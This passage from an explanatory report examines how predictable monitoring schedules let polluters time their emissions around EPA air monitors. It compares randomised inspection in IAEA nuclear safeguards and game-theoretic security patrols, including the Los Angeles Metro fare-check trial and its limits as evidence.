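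EPA officials suggested an innocent explanation, that agencies were servicing the monitors to prepare them for a pollution episode. Mu and colleagues reply that such maintenance should have finished before the pollution arrived, whereas these monitors missed the peaks. The pattern still doesn't prove intent at any particular site, because an agency might just fail to send technicians out when the air is bad.

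Filling in the missing readings would remove much of the temptation. Mu and colleagues estimated them by averaging readings from other monitors within 20 miles, weighted towards the closest. The method could fill only 39 percent of the gaps, because many monitors had no suitable neighbours. At the suspicious monitors, estimated fine-particle pollution was above 15 micrograms, the level of the annual limit, on 23 percent of the missing days the method could fill.

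### The EPA's own watchdog

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) used data from 2014 to 2020 to compare estimated pollution around 1,187 fine-particle sites on days when the monitors were on and days when they were off. Estimated pollution was about 9 percent higher on off days at sites that run every third day, and about 4 percent higher at sites that are supposed to run every day. The results for sites that run every sixth day were inconclusive.

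These figures are hard to reconcile with Zou's, which show a clear gap at one-in-six-day sites and almost none at one-in-three-day sites. The two studies cover different periods, and Zou's method is stronger. Zou compared scheduled monitoring days with other days, whereas the EPA Office of Inspector General compared days when monitors actually ran with days when they didn't, which include breakdowns and closures. The Inspector General's office also didn't adjust for weather or season, or exclude wildfire smoke. Its pollution estimates came from a model that draws partly on ground monitors, so they may be less accurate when the nearest monitor is off. At the one-in-three-day sites, whether the monitor was on explained only about 0.5% of the variation in pollution.

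A second analysis tested each site separately, which gives better evidence about which sites have the problem. Among 423 sites with intermittent schedules, 151 had significantly worse air when the monitor was off and only 17 had significantly worse air when it was on. If the differences arose by chance, the two numbers should be similar. At 609 daily sites, they were 22 and 24, so there is little sign that agencies generally switch off daily monitors when the air is bad. However, a less strict statistical test found significant differences at 114 daily sites, and 71 of these had worse air when the monitor was off.

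The watchdog stressed that its results don't show deliberate wrongdoing at any specific site, but it did describe one suspicious case. In 2017, Texas gave a company access to pollution readings every five minutes, and a news organisation later reported allegations that the company used them to adjust its emissions. Oklahoma had given one of the company's plants similar access, but withdrew it after receiving a similar allegation. Industry representatives told the EPA that adjusting production to the monitoring calendar wouldn't be worth the cost.

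An incorrect reading may leave an area without the pollution controls it needs. The EPA Office of Inspector General found 173 sites where pollution was significantly higher when the monitor was off. Correcting for this difference would raise the average above the current annual limit of 9 micrograms at 31 of those sites.

### Hiding the calendar

The watchdog recommended that the EPA stop publishing the calendar and that it regularly screen monitors for unusual patterns. The EPA disputed the findings and said its own analyses didn't support them, but it didn't share those analyses with the watchdog. It still accepted both recommendations. In December 2024, before the report came out, it agreed to stop posting future calendars and to send them only to state, local and tribal agencies and others who need them. It also promised to introduce a screening tool for fine-particle data by 30 January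 2026.

Keeping the calendar off the website is unlikely to solve the problem alone, because the local agencies whose warnings Zou studied will still receive it. If the EPA keeps the same three-day and six-day cycles, anyone with an old calendar can also work out the new dates by counting forward. To make the dates unpredictable, the EPA would have to draw them at random and tell the agencies only shortly beforehand. Zou doubts this would be practical, because technicians have to visit the sites and laboratories must process the filters.

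Even a secret monitoring calendar might not make the air cleaner at first. Suppose a city can reduce pollution for a day at a cost of $30,000, and the lower reading is worth $100,000 to it if the monitor is running. The city acts on every monitored day if the calendar is published. If the calendar is secret and the monitor has a one-in-six chance of running, the reduction is worth less than $17,000 on average, so the city stops acting and monitored days become as dirty as the rest. The benefit comes later, when accurate readings show that the area exceeds the limit and the state has to impose lasting controls.

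More frequent monitoring may be a better solution. Modern continuous monitors cost more to buy than filter-based ones, but they cost about $22,000 a year to run, compared with $41,000. As agencies adopted them, the share of fine-particle sites with intermittent schedules fell from 58 percent in 2014 to 20 percent in 2023. A continuous monitor, like the one on the Jersey City fire station, leaves no scheduled days off for polluters to exploit, but the agency that runs it can still turn it off.

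## Randomised inspection in nuclear safeguards and security patrols

Nuclear inspectors already use random dates and short notice, which may be impractical for filter-based air monitors. Under what are known as safeguards, the IAEA checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. In 2024, it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Its inspections include both regular and random visits.

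### Why nuclear inspections have deadlines

How often the IAEA needs to inspect depends on how quickly a state could turn diverted material into a bomb. The agency defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The agency also estimates the "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb if it had already made and tested everything else.

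| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of these, such as plutonium oxide | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 1–3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months |

A yearly stocktaking can reveal a slow theft of small amounts, but a state that took a significant quantity all at once could finish the metal parts for a weapon months before the next one. The agency therefore makes interim inspections between stocktakings. Its timeliness goal for each material determines how often and how thoroughly it has to check. For highly enriched uranium, the goal is to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month.

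However the agency schedules its inspections, it can meet such a goal only if the state lets inspectors in. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes how inspectors stopped work there in June 2025, when Israel began attacking nuclear sites. By November, they had returned to some undamaged sites, but Iran had refused them access to others despite 14 days' notice. Nobody had verified Iran's highly enriched uranium for five months. The stock included about 441 kg enriched to as much as 60 percent, or roughly ten significant quantities.

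### Random inspections at short notice

The standard safeguards agreement entitles states to at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at sites with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and to a week's notice elsewhere. It also allows the IAEA to make some routine inspections with no notice. The IAEA distinguishes between notice and predictability. A "short notice" inspection is one with less notice than the standard, a "random" inspection is one on a randomly chosen date, and a "short notice random inspection" is both.

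The agency developed the combined form for plants that make reactor fuel. Material passes through these plants all year, so some of it can arrive and leave between scheduled visits. Two plants could also hide a theft by lending each other material, so that inspectors count the same stock twice. The agency can prevent this by inspecting both plants at the same time, or by making random visits with too little notice for either plant to borrow material.

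Suppose each batch of uranium spends ten of the year's 250 working days at a plant, and inspectors visit four times. If the dates are fixed and far enough apart that no batch is present for two visits, the inspectors can check 16 percent of the batches, and the operator knows in advance that it can steal from the other 84 percent undetected. If each visit falls on a random day, every batch has a 15 percent chance of being present for at least one. The inspectors see about as much material as before, but the operator can't tell which batches they will miss.

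These inspections also rely on a "mailbox", to which the operator must send data about its operations almost as they happen, before it knows whether inspectors are coming. When inspectors arrive, they can compare the stock with what the operator has already declared. Without the mailbox, an operator with a few hours' warning could alter its records to hide missing uranium, even if it could not replace the uranium in that time.

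Centrifuge plants that enrich uranium for reactor fuel pose a different problem, because they could secretly enrich some of it further. At plants that declare enrichment of 5 percent or less, the agency uses limited frequency unannounced access. Inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice to look around, measure radiation and take samples, under rules that protect the plant's technical secrets.

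The agreements limit how far the agency can deter evasion by inspecting more often. At sites with little nuclear material, it may make no more than one routine inspection a year, so it can vary only the date, the notice it gives and the thoroughness of the visit.

### When one random visit can replace three

Avenhaus and Krieger work through a case from European nuclear power stations, which keep spent fuel in sealed casks in nearby stores. Inspectors can visit after three, six and nine months, and they take a full inventory at the end of the year. To steal a significant quantity, the operator has to break the seal on one cask. Inspectors check a random sample of the seals, and each check takes about five minutes. If they check 50 of 100 seals, they have a 50 percent chance of finding the broken one.

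The table shows how many seals inspectors need to check to detect a theft after six months on average, even if the operator picks the best time for it. It assumes that the operator chooses the date of the theft at the start of the year. The seal counts and checking times are from Avenhaus and Krieger, and the dates are calculated from their model.

| Interim visits | Dates | Seals checked per visit | Seals checked in total | Checking time per visit |
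|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After 3 months (40% chance) or 6 months (60%) | 84 | 84 | 7 hours |
| 2 | After 3 and 6 months | 50 | 100 | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | After 3, 6 and 9 months | 46 | 138 | 3 hours 50 minutes |

One random visit can therefore replace three scheduled ones, with about 40 percent fewer seals to check. Inspectors have only two or three hours a day for checking seals, so the single visit would take three or four days, compared with six days for the three shorter visits.

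Most of this saving comes from inspecting more thoroughly. A single visit fixed at six months would achieve the same result if inspectors checked all 100 seals, so randomising the date saves only 16 checks. The random date also works less well if the operator can wait for the inspectors to leave and then steal the fuel. The theft would go undetected until the end of the year, an average of 7.2 months. A fixed visit that checks every seal still limits that time to six months, and the two-visit plan needs no randomness.

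Spent fuel has a conversion time of one to three months, so detection after an average of six months may be far too late. The answer changes if inspectors must find the theft within three months. With three visits and 46 seals checked per visit, they have at least a 46 percent chance, whenever the theft occurs. With a single visit, they can't guarantee more than a 33 percent chance, even if they check every seal and are equally likely to come on any of the three dates. Under the 40–60 plan in the table, an operator who steals fuel just after the six-month date is certain to escape detection for another six months.

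Avenhaus and Krieger note that their calculation doesn't match the agency's practice, because the agency doesn't adjust the thoroughness of each visit to the number of visits. They also compare inspectors who choose all their dates at the start of the year with inspectors who decide as they go along. With two visits and three possible dates, inspectors gain nothing by deciding later, though the operator can. They suggest assuming that the operator will wait and watch, and letting the inspectors plan whichever way is easier. An agency can therefore draw its dates in January and book staff for them, as long as it can keep the list secret for a year.

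It is much harder to find out whether random visits deter states than to calculate how long a theft would go unnoticed. Known diversions are rare, and the agency can't randomly assign inspection schedules to countries. Deterrence is easier to measure for security patrols, because some of them deal with offences that happen every day.

### Patrols against an attacker who watches first

An airport's police can't guard every terminal all the time, and an attacker can watch them for weeks before choosing a target. Researchers model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first, as in inspector leadership. The police commit to a probability for each possible patrol, and a computer draws each day's patrol at random using those probabilities. The police don't have to publish them, because the model assumes the attacker will work them out by watching.

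Suppose an airport has two terminals and one patrol team, which stops any attack at the terminal where it is stationed. If an attack on the busy terminal A succeeds, the attacker gains 8 and the airport loses 20. If an attack on the quieter terminal B succeeds, the attacker gains 4 and the airport loses 4.

| Days the team guards A | Attacker's average gain at A | Attacker's average gain at B | Target chosen | Airport's average loss |
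|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.00 | 0 | A | 20.00 |
| 50% | 4.00 | 2.00 | A | 10.00 |
| 66% | 2.72 | 2.64 | A | 6.80 |
| 68% | 2.56 | 2.72 | B | 2.72 |
| 100% | 0 | 4.00 | B | 4.00 |

Under the best plan, the team guards A just over two thirds of the time. This makes B slightly more attractive to the attacker, and an attack there does much less harm. If the team always guarded A, the attacker could strike B without risk. Splitting the time evenly between the terminals would be much worse, because the attacker would choose A and succeed half the time.

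Real agencies have many more targets and constraints, so they need software to find the best probabilities. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) lists ARMOR and IRIS as the two major systems then using this model, and several others followed.

| System | Agency | What the software randomises |
|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Los Angeles airport police | Checkpoints and dog patrols |
| IRIS | US Federal Air Marshal Service | Which flights carry air marshals |
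| PROTECT | US Coast Guard | Patrols in ports such as Boston and New York |
| TRUSTS | Los Angeles Sheriff's Department | Fare checks on trains and in stations |

Software also avoids a human bias: people who try to produce a random sequence tend to repeat choices too rarely. If the airport's planner never sends the team to B two days running, an attacker who sees it there today knows that B will be unguarded tomorrow, when an attack there is worth 4 instead of about 2.7. A manager who rejects the computer's schedule because it has the team at A for six days in a row creates the same kind of pattern.

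Randomising gives less protection if the schedule leaks. *Who Let the Guards Out* (2024), which presents a tool for displaying patrol plans, assumes that an intelligent adversary can obtain the patrol schedule and gives this as the reason to randomise it. Randomising works if the adversary learns only the probabilities. If an insider passes on each day's draw, the attacker can wait for a day when A is unguarded, and the airport loses 20. The police can reduce this risk by drawing the patrol as late as possible and telling few people, but officers must then be ready to work at either terminal.

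### The fare-check trial in Los Angeles

The most informative test of these systems took place on the Los Angeles Metro, which had about 300,000 riders a day and no ticket barriers. The first version of TRUSTS gave each team a fixed list of trains and stations for the day. In four of five early trials, something interrupted the patrol, such as an arrest or a passenger without a ticket. Once officers missed a train, the rest of the list was often useless.

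In *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014) replaced a fixed patrol schedule with a plan for every station and time. After a delay, an officer uses a smartphone app to get a new schedule from the team's current position. In their simulations of four transit lines, fare revenue fell by less than 5 percent when the chance of an interruption rose from zero to 25 percent.

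They tested the new version on the Blue Line over 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Teams of two officers patrolled for up to two hours a day, using the game-theoretic schedule on 11 days and a simpler random schedule on the other ten. The simpler schedule gave every available next step an equal chance, a method the researchers say most security agencies use when they automate patrols. Both schedules could adapt to delays, and officers could ask for a different location if they thought the current one was a waste of time. Nobody told the officers which type of schedule they had.

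| Average per 30 minutes | Game-theoretic schedule | Simpler random schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.8 | 60.9 |
| Warnings | 10.4 | 6.5 |
| Citations | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Total caught | 15.5 | 9.6 |
| Caught per 100 passengers checked | 16.0 | 15.7 |

Officers caught 63 percent more fare dodgers with the game-theoretic schedule, a statistically significant difference. The last row, calculated from the published averages, shows that this was mostly because they checked 59 percent more passengers. The share of those passengers without a valid ticket was almost the same under both schedules. The software had used passenger numbers to send officers to busier trains and stations, so they met more people in the same time, but it was hardly any better at finding places where a larger share of passengers were dodging the fare.

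Delle Fave and colleagues note that a fixed patrol at the busiest stations might have caught just as many people over such a short period. They had no time to test this, so the trial compared two kinds of random schedule and can't show how much difference unpredictability itself makes. They expect passengers to learn the locations of fixed patrols eventually, which was one of the sheriff's department's main reasons for wanting random ones.

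The statistical test may also overstate the precision of the result. It treats each half-hour as an independent sample, but the same two officers usually worked several in a row, so a keen team or an unusually busy day could have affected all of those half-hours.

The record of schedule changes shows that officers asked to go somewhere more promising on eight of the ten days with the simpler schedule, but never with the game-theoretic one. This suggests that officers follow a random plan more willingly when it sends them where they expect to find offenders. An agency that rewards officers for catches should expect them to avoid quiet places, even when patrols need to go there occasionally to stay unpredictable.

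The trial didn't measure deterrence because, as the researchers acknowledge, passengers had too little time to learn the patrol pattern and change their behaviour. Even in a longer trial, the number of people caught would be a poor measure of deterrence, because a schedule that persuaded more passengers to buy tickets would leave fewer to catch. Researchers would need an independent count of fare dodgers, like the one mystery shoppers made of illegal fish in Chile.

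### Weaker evidence from other patrols

*AI for Social Impact* (2020) explains that fare evasion suited a field trial because offences were frequent and the researchers had direct access to the data. Terrorist attacks are too rare for such a trial, so airport and port patrols are much harder to evaluate.

*Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) describes a counter-terrorism exercise on the Los Angeles Metro. Eighty officers in 23 teams protected ten stations, first using a schedule drawn up by people and then one generated by software. Every half-hour, observers rated their agreement with 12 statements about security at their station. They gave the software's schedule higher ratings on 11 of the 12.

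These ratings measure how secure the stations seemed to observers. The order of the two schedules could explain part of the difference, because by the second session the officers had already spent three hours patrolling the same line and an hour discussing how it had gone. A fairer test would repeat the exercise several times and vary which schedule came first.

The same researchers tried a schedule against ordinary crime, with two teams patrolling 14 stations for two hours on each of two days. The officers wrote five citations and made two arrests, and found the schedule easy to follow. The trial had no comparison schedule, so it tested only whether the system was workable.

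Sarit Kraus, one of the researchers in the Blue Line trial, still described TRUSTS in *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) as the only one of these systems truly evaluated in the field. More recent work on fare checks also focuses on catches. *Visible or Covert?*, from June 2026, judges inspection strategies by the number of fare dodgers detected per unit of inspection time, including time spent between vehicles. This measures efficiency better than the number of passengers checked, but as a measure of deterrence it has the same limitation.

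Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues proposed a controlled trial of about a year to find out how passengers respond to game-theoretic patrols. They said such long experiments interfere with everyday work, so security agencies usually avoid them.
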